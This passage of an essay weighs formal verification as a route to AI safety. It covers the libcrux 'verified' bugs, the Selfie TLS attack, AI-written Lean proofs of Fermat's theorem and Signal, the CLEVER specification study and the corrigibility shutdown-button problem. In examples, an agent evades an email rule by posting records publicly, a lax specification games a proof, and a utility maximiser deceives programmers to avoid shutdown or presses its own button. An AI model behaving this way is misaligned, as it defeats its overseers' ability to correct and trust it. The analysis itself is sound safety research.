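The most prominent recent use of Lean was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to roughly 17 million lines. It is too long for anyone to read, but the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker in November 2026 and declared "full confidence" in it. Readers have very little to check by eye, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state using definitions from Lean's library, and mathematicians have had since 1859 to agree on what it means. The claims proved about software are seldom so short or so well understood.

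### The dispute over libcrux

Software labelled "verified" can still contain vulnerabilities, as a public dispute showed in 2026. Projects at Google and the messaging service Signal use code from libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries made by the company Cryspen. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a firm that audits cryptographic code, Cryspen advertised that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offered "the highest level of assurance". The firm's researcher Nadim Kobeissi tried to find the verification boundary, the line between what has a machine-checked proof and what people trust without one. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code.

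#### The nine in unverified code

One of the nine errors caused decryption failures in Signal because two versions of the code for different processors ordered bytes differently. Another was in a 32-bit counter that gives each message a number that must never repeat. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero, and an attacker could use the repeated numbers to forge messages or recover text.

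Two more concerned ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, whoever verifies a signature must reject it if any number in one part of it is as large as 130,994. A programmer doubled one constant by mistake, and libcrux compared the numbers with 262,066 instead. The signature format cannot encode anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. The slip dated from January 2025, and Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reported that Cryspen fixed it on 4 March 2026. ("CE Labs" is Symbolic Software's name for Cryspen.)

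An attempt to prove that the verifier followed the standard would have failed at this point and exposed the error, but nobody had completed such a proof. Cryspen's build files listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding. The files set the proof checker to accept the higher-level modules, including the main signing and verification logic, without proof.

#### A wrong constant

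ML-KEM is a related standard that two computers use to agree on a secret key. It works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses them to d bits to save space. To decompress a number x, a computer multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division discards the remainder, so programmers add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing so that the result rounds correctly.

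Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM added 1,664 during decompression, whatever the value of d. That constant is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the specification's author had apparently used it for both operations. With d = 4, decompressing 0 gave 1,664 / 16 = 104 instead of 0, and decompressing 1 gave 312 instead of 208. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* claimed that the specification disagreed with the standard on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is a slight overstatement, because for d = 11 the two formulas agree on about 69 per cent of inputs, including 0.

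The program that people run used the right formula, but the specification did not. An attempt to prove that the two matched would have failed and uncovered the mistake. The mistake remained from August 2024 because Cryspen had set the checker to accept the module connecting the program to the specification without proof. A specification error is most dangerous when the program contains the same error, because the proof then succeeds.

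#### A false proof

The other error was in a lemma about a libcrux function that unpacks 24 bytes into sixteen 12-bit numbers, each between 0 and 4,095. The lemma limited each result to one bit, 0 or 1, because someone had copied it from a one-bit function and not changed the bound from 1 to 12. A false lemma is worse than a missing one because it can produce a contradiction when combined with true facts, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

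Any checker would have rejected the lemma if somebody had run it. But Cryspen's build settings classed the module as slow and skipped its proofs by default, and the search program for this lemma accepted everything in that mode. Symbolic Software found no setting in the code repository that turned on the full check. Cryspen's table of verified modules still listed the module's correctness as "yes", although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

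The other two errors inside the boundary were a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption and a definition of multiplication that squared the first number and ignored the second. All four errors were in specifications or proofs, and Symbolic Software itself reports that the corresponding programs computed the right answers.

#### Kinds of failure, and Amazon's library

Kobeissi sorted the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises:

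- Processor instructions behave differently from the model of them in the proofs.
- The code that calls the verified functions omits a required check or mishandles errors.
- The specification is consistent but lacks a constraint that users need. Some cryptocurrencies, for example, need each signature to have only one valid form.
- The code that joins verified parts together uses the wrong variable or the wrong order.
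- The specification or the proof is itself wrong.

Only the last type can occur in a proof, and developers can avoid two of its causes by rejecting unproved modules and running every proof on every change.

Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libraries with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. Both had the same types of failure, but Amazon's developers said that their proofs covered only parts of the library. They also ran the proofs automatically on every change and kept machine-readable records of what they had verified for which processors. The library's ML-KEM code comes from the mlkem-native project, whose developers publish a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs and ask readers to report any risks it omits.

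Amazon's proofs are also partial. In May 2026 its cloud division, AWS (2026), counted 191 proofs for the C code of its ML-KEM software and 193 for ML-DSA. These cover memory and type errors, but not whether the code computes the right answer. Another 36 proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA cover the assembly code, including its results and whether its running time could reveal secrets. The comparison favours Amazon on candour and routine, but it doesn't show that Amazon's code has fewer bugs.

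#### The developers' reply

On 12 February 2026, after the first reports, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, argued in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Users still have to trust the proof tools, the compilers and any unverified code. He wrote that libcrux was a young pre-release library, that Cryspen documented which modules it had verified, and that bugs were to be expected outside them. He took the blame for one bug, in a fallback routine that his own test machines never ran.

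Bhargavan's best evidence came from HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers verified 245,000 lines of source code, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines.

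He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and Symbolic Software published the errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs in direct response. The two sides mean different things by the phrase. Bhargavan's claim was consistent with all four findings inside the boundary if "code" means the instructions that a computer executes. Outside testing also gives the claim some support, since the researcher bshastry found no differences in about 10 million comparisons between libcrux's ML-KEM code and other implementations. But if "verified" means that a computer has checked a proof against a correct specification, the claim was wrong for the modules in question.

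Bhargavan also wrote that every change had to pass verification again before Cryspen merged it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the skipped modules, and it is the weakest part of the reply. Users who read "yes" in the table could not have known that nobody had run the proof.

Symbolic Software accused Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes and later adopting them, while Bhargavan asked critics to be constructive and patient. In its advisory of 12 February, Cryspen (2026) credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues, and it has since promised an advisory for every release that fixes a bug. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026) reproduces a May 2026 advisory about an ML-DSA routine for Intel-type processors that could accept an invalid signature made under a maliciously generated key.

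#### The translation

A computer can also check a proof of the wrong program. Cryspen's developers write libcrux in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it in 35 stages into F*, the language of the proofs. Nobody has proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning. When a number grows too large, ordinary addition in Rust stops the program in test builds, but in the builds that users receive, the number silently wraps round to a small or negative value. The translated version always stops, so the proof doesn't cover the wrapped result.

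A second gap concerns rotation, an operation that shifts the bits of a number round in a circle. The description of rotation given to F* specified only that the result is a number of the right size. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places, and a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would have passed the same proof.

These examples come from Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026). The firm wrote the vulnerable programs itself to demonstrate the gaps, and they are not bugs in Cryspen's products. It also confirmed that hax works as claimed for simple arithmetic with bounded loops and exact specifications. Unlike Lean, F* relies on Z3, an automatic solver, for most logical questions and has no small independent kernel to check the answers, so a bug in the much larger solver could make F* accept a false claim.

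### A protocol that talked to itself

The attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019 involved no coding error and no skipped proof. TLS 1.3 lets two computers that already share a secret key use it to identify each other instead of exchanging certificates. Suppose that Alice and Bob share such a key, and that each sometimes opens connections and sometimes accepts them. The attack works as follows:

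1. Alice sends Bob a message to open a connection, and an attacker on the network intercepts it.
2. The attacker sends the message back to Alice, who treats it as a request from Bob.
3. Alice replies, using the shared key, and the attacker returns the reply to her as well.
4. Alice's software finds that the reply came from someone who knows the key, and accepts the connection.

Alice now thinks she is connected to Bob, but she is connected to herself. The attacker never learns the key and cannot read the messages, but if Alice sends Bob a file to keep as a backup, she stores it on her own machine and believes Bob has it. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack, which they called Selfie, on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation.

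Several teams had analysed TLS 1.3 before its release, some with automated tools. Their security proofs assumed that each shared key belonged to one client and one server whose roles did not change. The theorems hold under that assumption, because a client that never acts as a server cannot answer itself, but they did not cover one of the ways in which people would use the protocol. Users can prevent the attack by keeping to the assumption or by tying the identities of both parties to the key.

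### What seL4 has delivered

The seL4 team proved properties of nearly the whole program, which Cryspen had not yet done. The exceptions, such as the assembly and start-up code, are short and public. For some processors, the team also proved that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does, so users of those versions need not trust the compiler. The proofs still depend on the hardware. Some devices, such as network cards, can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs apply only if these devices are switched off, trustworthy or confined by other hardware.

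In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read memory the hardware was supposed to protect. The seL4 developers added a defence to their version for those processors. Checking the proof could not have revealed the flaw, because the error was in the proof's assumption that the processor worked as described.

In their 2009 account of the project, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and that the proof work exposed another 144. Most were ordinary slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The proved code's clean record since then suggests that the proofs caught nearly all such defects. But the program is small, a skilled team wrote it with verification in mind, and the proof work took about 20 person-years.

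### What remains of the first premise

Machine checking almost entirely removes one cause of the failures behind Dai's first premise, provided that the developers check the whole proof with a reliable kernel. The checker rejects a proof with a missing case, and an author who relies on an extra condition has to state it. The proof for checking many RSA signatures at once, which relied on the unstated assumption that all the messages were different, would have failed the check. If all proofs were checked this way, Dai's first fear would be minor.

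The remaining errors are in the definitions, the model of the machine, the unproved axioms and the unverified code around the proof. They are easier to look for than errors in a long proof, because a reviewer can read a specification of a few hundred lines and ignore the millions of proof steps. Kobeissi found the wrong constant by comparing a formula with the published standard. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, because a checked proof is very unlikely to be invalid but can still be about the wrong thing. Experts can miss this for years, as they did with TLS 1.3.

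For ML-KEM, the right formula was in a public document, so anyone could check the specification against it. The developers of a friendly AI would have no such document, and a mistake in their definition might look as plausible as `0 ≤ budget - spent`.

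## Can AI do decades of proof work in a few years?

Dai's fourth premise was that researchers would not have decades to find their mistakes and improve their methods. When he wrote, skilled people needed years to prove things about even a small program. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of millions of lines in days or weeks, so the time it takes to write proofs no longer supports the premise.

### What proofs used to cost

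The usual comparison is seL4, whose proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, so ten people can do 20 person-years of work in two years. Some reports confuse person-years with calendar years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, for example, gives the time as twenty years. At 220 working days a year, the seL4 team proved a little over two lines of code per person per day. At that speed, a program of a million lines would need 2,000 person-years, and few people have the skills.

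In 2025 AI was only beginning to change this. A researcher at Galois, a company that works on formal verification, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to translate an old paper about concurrent programs into Lean. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the agent completed many complex proof steps alone, but the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. The most damaging mistakes were rare misunderstandings of a concept. Lean did not reject them, and the agent wrote them into its comments and relied on them later. More than 60 per cent of the code consisted of definitions, and Lean could not check whether they were the right ones.

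### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the original proof in the 1990s, and it uses so much modern number theory that a formal version has to include a large part of that theory. A group at Imperial College London had funding to work on a formal version from October 2024 to September 2029, and planned in that time only to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

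Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and after that only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The AI agents broke the proof into a tree of smaller statements with Fermat's theorem at the top. They wrote the statements, reviewed one another's, and proved them in parallel, adapting 106 files from the Imperial group and another earlier project. After eleven days the tree contained 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, about six times as many lines as Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics. The agents tended to overestimate the work ahead. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening.

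Some of the statements the agents wrote were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Mistakes like this slowed the work but could not have produced a false theorem, because nobody can prove a false statement from consistent axioms, and the tree was not complete until every statement in it had a proof.

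The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the statements it depended on were true. A "proved" mark on the top theorem therefore did not rule out problems such as two theorems that relied on each other. The team recompiled everything outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built the whole tree as a single project. That build would have failed if any step had been missing or if the proof had used an axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A tool from the non-profit that develops Lean then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement written using only Mathlib. Finally, a second kernel, written by other programmers in a different language, accepted every step.

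The agents also had to define many objects that Mathlib lacked, such as modular curves. A mistake in one of these definitions could have blocked the proof, but it could not have weakened the result, because the final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. So people could leave all the intermediate definitions to the AI.

The proof is awkward to maintain. About a fifth of its lines are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the codebase. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 26 per cent of the proof files changed and 19 per cent needed individual repair. This matters little for a theorem that will never change, but developers change software constantly and have to update its proofs each time.

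The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. According to Hindustan Times, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude and published only the Lean code, without a conventional written proof.

### Proofs about software

Proofs about an AI design are more like proofs about software than proofs in number theory, because a useful statement about a program is usually long and full of definitions that people have to get right.

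The gains were modest at first. In June 2026 Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit behind Lean, described how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore had verified part of Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets. That part checks that code uses references to data safely. The work produced 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but a person still had to find the new proof strategies.

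By September, AI agents could write proofs at a low price. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), they produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code, at an estimated average of a few dollars per line of code. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel cost roughly $300 per line of code, assuming an expert costs $150,000 a year. A kernel is harder to verify than most cryptographic code, and the seL4 team had to build many of its methods first, so some of the difference is not due to AI.

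#### Signal

The largest of these projects was Google DeepMind's. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proofs are about the library's compiled machine code, the instructions that a processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a translation like the one that Cryspen's proofs depend on.

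The project began with AI agents drafting two sets of definitions under human guidance. One described in Lean what the processor's instructions do, and the other stated the security properties. The properties included forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes private again after a temporary break-in). According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification.

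Agents running on Google's Gemini model then wrote the proofs without human help. Tom's Hardware reported that about 1.2 million lines dealt with the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million with the compiled program. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Afterwards, agents marked about 1 per cent of the code for people to review more closely. The whole job took four weeks.

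The conclusions depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. At 50 lines to a page, those lines would fill about 520 pages, and the proofs would fill 130,000. Line counts are a rough measure, though. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the length of the proof as over three million lines, while the paper published the same day gives about 6.5 million in all.

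EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. They do not cover how the library generates keys, and they assume that the underlying cryptographic components are secure. Against an attacker with a quantum computer, they cover only the secrecy of the opening handshake. That proof is symbolic, meaning it assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key.

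DeepMind also had help, because Signal's foundation had already verified smaller pieces of the code, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The four weeks are therefore not how long the job would take from scratch. The article also reported that Google would not disclose what the work cost.

To test whether the specifications could distinguish good code from bad, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. The system proved that each altered program violated a security theorem. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to a Wired report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier 2026).

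The researchers told readers where their own time had gone: "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

### Why people can use a proof from an AI they do not trust

Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Similarly, finding the prime factors of a large number may take years, but anyone can check them in a moment by multiplying them together, no matter who supplied them. Whether a Lean proof is valid likewise depends only on its steps, so if a sound kernel accepts a proof written by a deceptive AI, the statement still follows from the axioms.

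This works only if the AI controls nothing except the proof. It must not be able to change the statement or any definition the statement depends on. It must not add axioms or leave gaps with `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. People need to run the checker on a machine the AI cannot alter, preferably with a second kernel as well. The tool that compared Fermat's theorem with a reference file was used to rule out a changed statement and extra axioms.

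The same division of labour works for one person with an AI assistant. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), the human author is responsible for the formal specifications, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes and repairs the proofs. Readers can check a result using the finished proof, without repeating the search that found it.

The kernel can check that a proof matches its formal statement, but no program can check that a specification matches what people want, because nobody has written that down in Lean. When a specification is too strict, the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason, but when it is too lax, the proof succeeds and the error can go unnoticed. An AI rewarded for finishing proofs could therefore learn to write lax specifications without intending to deceive. If asked to prove that a purchasing system never overspends, it might offer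 `0 ≤ budget - spent`, the empty guarantee from the last section, and the kernel would accept the proof.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that specifications written by people also carry this danger. They studied CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with a description in plain English and a Lean specification written by people. An AI system has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the human one, then write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best systems completed one problem. Sosso and colleagues tried three newer systems, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, with better tools and more time, and the best completed 59.

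Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. The AI systems reported that 80 of the 161 human specifications were wrong, and gave arguments or counterexamples. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Four other problems were impossible for different reasons, two of them because a solution would have settled an open question in mathematics. The systems seldom failed when the human specification was sound. The best one wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of 78 such problems, or 92.3 per cent.

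Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where the author meant "if … then". For example, a program might be required to return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. Someone might formalise this as "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can satisfy that for every list, because it is false for the empty one. An attempted proof exposes this kind of error at once.

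But attempted proofs exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the AI systems wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. The system built on Claude did so for 34 problems. This happened more often when the mistake made the specification weaker. Most of the errors were found in the other part of the test, when a system wrote its own specification and tried to prove the two equivalent.

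These were small problems of the kind programmers get in job interviews, and the people who wrote the specifications knew Lean well. Half-page specifications were still wrong about half the time, and several years of faster proving would not have revealed all the errors.

### Did help with the definitions come in time?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals in which a verifier would check an AI's outputs against a safety specification, using a mathematical model of how the world responds to them. Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but thought the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people model the world and specify what counts as harm. Experts had spent millions of hours on such models over several decades, so adding many AI systems that were only as good as human experts might not transform the work. A superintelligence might, but Dickson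 argued that its help would come too late.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposals, accepts that people would have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than before, and argues that AI could solve much of this problem. An AI assistant could draft parts of a model, suggest changes, and look for counterexamples, cases where the current version has consequences that would surprise the person who wrote it. The paper argues against automating the modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate sabotage would then pass into the model. It says human experts should stay in charge and be able to read the whole model. As a sign of progress in proving, it cites a rise in scores on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, from 26 to 63 per cent in a year.

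Both sides expected AI to get better at proving, and the results of 2026 went far beyond the evidence either had cited. They disagreed about models and specifications, and the new evidence on those is mixed.

For software, Dickson was too pessimistic. AI agents drafted the processor definitions and security properties for Signal, and ordinary commercial models found 80 faulty specifications that people had missed. Neither job needed a superintelligence. But Dickson was right that specifications are the hard part, since DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on them even with this help. The company has also kept to the limit in the reply. Infobae reported that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without control.

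The 2026 results do not test the main part of Dickson's objection, which was about modelling the physical world. A processor's designers publish a manual of what each instruction is supposed to do, so an agent can write a model from it and people can check the model against it. Nobody has a manual for how a new virus will affect a human body, or for how millions of people will respond to a message. The Guaranteed Safe AI reply is that a model need not be precise if it errs on the side of caution, but faster proofs don't show whether such models are feasible.

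Whether AI's help with proofs came too late depends on what it was supposed to prevent. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz wrote in 2026 that leading AI systems could already find and exploit software flaws very quickly. In computer security, AI became able to prove programs correct at about the same time as it became able to attack them, and defenders still have to verify a great deal of old code. Chaudhuri said that the method was a long way from covering all the world's software. For AGI the timing is less clear. The systems that now write proofs might not be dangerous enough to make the help too late, but nobody has yet used them on a specification of friendliness.

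### How much time definitions need

If Soares and Fallenstein were right, people could work on a proof only between having a design and using it. If that gap were a few months, they would not have time for a proof that takes many person-years, but they could finish one that takes four weeks if they already knew what to prove.

Making proofs easier to write also removes some of the errors caused by simplification. Lindell treated Bluetooth's elliptic curve as an abstract group, which is a natural way to keep a proof short enough for people to write and read. An AI that proves things about compiled code has less need to simplify. An attempt to prove the real Bluetooth software secure against altered points would have failed, because the devices hashed only the x-coordinates. Cryptographers might then have found the flaw in weeks instead of nine years.

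Definitions also took years, but most of that time passed while people tried schemes in new settings, attacked them, and noticed what the definitions had left out, rather than in writing proofs. Twelve years passed between Rabin's scheme and the definition of secure encryption that cryptographers later accepted as the right one. Rogaway and his colleagues needed up to nine years to replace their 1997 definition with one that matched how engineers used encryption.

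AI can speed up some of that too. It can search for attacks, restore old bugs to see whether a specification rules them out, and write a second specification to compare with the first. But these methods need something independent to check a definition against. The CLEVER problems had plain English descriptions, and Signal had published security goals, running code and a history of known bugs. A definition of friendliness would have to cover systems nobody has built and failures nobody has seen, so the time needed to get it right may have shrunk much less than the time needed to prove that a design meets it.

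## Can "safe" or "friendly" be defined precisely enough to prove?

Faster proofs are useful only if people know what to prove. Dai's second premise was that friendliness is harder to define exactly than security. Attempts since 2011 to define friendliness, or some small part of it, mostly support this premise, though a few narrow safety properties have turned out to be easy to state.

### What a definition of secure encryption has

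The standard definition of secure encryption uses a guessing game. A coin toss picks one of two messages, and the attacker sees only the encrypted version and has to guess which message was picked.

The rules of a cryptographic security game list everything that can pass between the attacker and the scheme, so a proof has to consider only what an attacker could do with those things. The attacker's goal is fixed. It must guess a single bit set by a coin flip, and a trivial program can tell who won by comparing the guess with the coin. Cryptographers still needed more than a decade to settle the rules.

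An AGI acting in the world has no fixed list of moves. It could affect people through anything it says, builds or buys, or persuades someone else to do. Nobody has reduced what it should achieve to a yes-or-no test, and no program can check afterwards whether things went well.

People disagree about which effects count as "harm", though the word may look easier to define than "friendly". *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) describes how safety engineers have for decades tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment, and how governments and researchers now want them to include the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms.

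*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that formal definitions of harm differ too. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, it harms her if it causes the bad outcome. Suppose an AI kills a patient by cutting the power to her ventilator at the moment a storm would have cut it anyway. The AI harmed her on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one, because she would have died either way.

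*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers a causal definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. This definition is exact enough for a proof, but someone has to choose the default. For example, a doctor who withholds a cure from a dying patient does harm if the default is recovery, but not if the default is death.

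### How a valid proof can permit the harm

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification says and what people wanted it to say. Suppose that a company gives an AI agent access to its email and files and wants the agent never to leak customer records. An engineer writes this rule:

*For every action in a plan: if the action emails a customer record to x, then x is a company address.*

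Suppose a rule forbids an AI agent from emailing company records to outsiders, and someone proves that all the agent's plans satisfy the rule. An outside contractor then asks for some records. The agent copies them to a public web page and emails the contractor a link. The email contains no records, so the plan satisfies the rule and the proof is valid, but anyone on the internet can read the records.

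If the engineer adds a rule about web pages, the agent might use a shared folder or a calendar invitation instead. Each rule closes one route, and the proof doesn't cover routes the rules leave out. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to find one of these routes, only to search for a way of doing the job that the rules allow.

### Harm to systems that nobody has described

The engineer might prefer to require that the agent not damage anything in any way. One commenter in the online discussion of Dickson's 2024 criticism argued that nobody could specify such a requirement.

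The commenter favoured verified software and thought that a program could come with a proof that it never overflows its memory or runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more work, a proof could cover everything the program is supposed to do, whatever inputs it receives. But the commenter saw no way to prove that the program never sends a sequence of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a MySQL 5.1.32 server, an old version of a common database program, somewhere on the internet. Such a proof would have to rule out every harmful pattern in the program's behaviour, including undiscovered ones. Forbidding the program to affect anything would avoid the problem but make the program useless.

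"Cannot be specified" is slightly too strong. Anyone can write "for every possible server, the program's requests do no damage", but no useful program satisfies this, because for any sequence of requests there could be a server with a bug that exactly this sequence triggers. If the specification covers only the servers that exist, a proof needs their code, and nobody has the code of every system on the internet. The commenter thought biology was a far harder case. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA poses no threat to people would require a model of the human body that covers every indirect effect.

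A defender of provable safety replied that he wanted to protect infrastructure from AI, not to prove an AI harmless. If the developers of a database prove that no sequence of requests can damage it, the proof covers every program that connects, so they don't need a model of the AI. This approach is much more promising than it was in 2024, because AI agents can now write software proofs in weeks. But it protects only verified systems. Another participant objected that an AGI could act outside those systems, and nobody can rebuild the human immune system to a specification.

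### Corrigibility

Even if nobody can specify everything that people value, it may be possible to specify an AI that lets people correct its mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. By default, an AI that maximises some goal has a reason to resist correction, since it will usually achieve less of that goal if people switch it off or give it a different one.

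They studied the simplest correction, a shutdown button, in a world with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁. It then makes an observation o, which shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U, a formula that gives every course of events a score. The programmers have a first attempt at stating their goals, U_N, which may be wrong, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a U that meets five conditions:

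1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from continuing its work, U_S gives 1 point for shutting down and 0 for refusing, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent then expects 5.5 points. If it can deceive the programmers into leaving the button alone and loses 2 points by doing so, it expects 8, so it deceives them. If shutting down gives 20 points instead, the agent expects 15 points if it does nothing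 and 20 if it makes sure somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

#### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score in both cases. The version in the paper is:

```
U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂)           if nobody has pressed the button
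U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁)   if somebody has pressed it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]
```

The term E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is the average score that the agent expects from U_N after taking action a₁, given that nobody presses the button. With 10 points for working and 1 for shutting down, f is 9. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets 1 + 9 = 10 for shutting down and 0 + 9 = 9 for refusing, so it shuts down. If nobody presses it, the agent also gets 10, for working. Deceiving the programmers would leave it with 8 in either case, so it has no reason to deceive them.

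Soares and colleagues proved in general that their agent shuts down on command and will not give up anything, however small, to change the chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. Until somebody presses it, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises U_N, the utility function for normal operation, and believes that nobody will ever press the button.

#### Where it fails

The theorems are correct, but the agent is not corrigible. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores shutdown commands scores 100 under U_N, while software that obeys them scores 99 because it takes a little longer to write. U_S gives −1,000 if somebody presses the button and the machines keep going. But f then rises to 1,100 and cancels the punishment, so the software that ignores commands still scores 100 and the agent still writes it. A larger punishment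 would be cancelled in the same way, so the agent has no incentive to make its subordinates obey shutdown commands.

It also has an incentive to press its own button. Suppose that U_N gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the formula gives the same 10 when the arm presses it. The agent therefore expects 10 points instead of 5 and builds the arm. On a larger scale, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after a bad result so that people would press it.

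Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with subordinate machines, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad bets. Soares and colleagues also doubted that "shut down" could be easily defined. An AI halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its cranes at once, but one that must first make the site safe has to keep parts of itself running for hours or days. It was also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping itself and its subordinates obedient. An agent told to put this above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

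All this supports Dai's premise. Four researchers formally defined a tiny part of safety for a world with three steps and proved what they set out to prove, yet their agent would still build an arm to press its own button. But they found these faults on paper, by working out what the formula implied, before anyone had built such an agent, whereas it took attackers to expose the faults in the TLS definitions.

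### Later attempts

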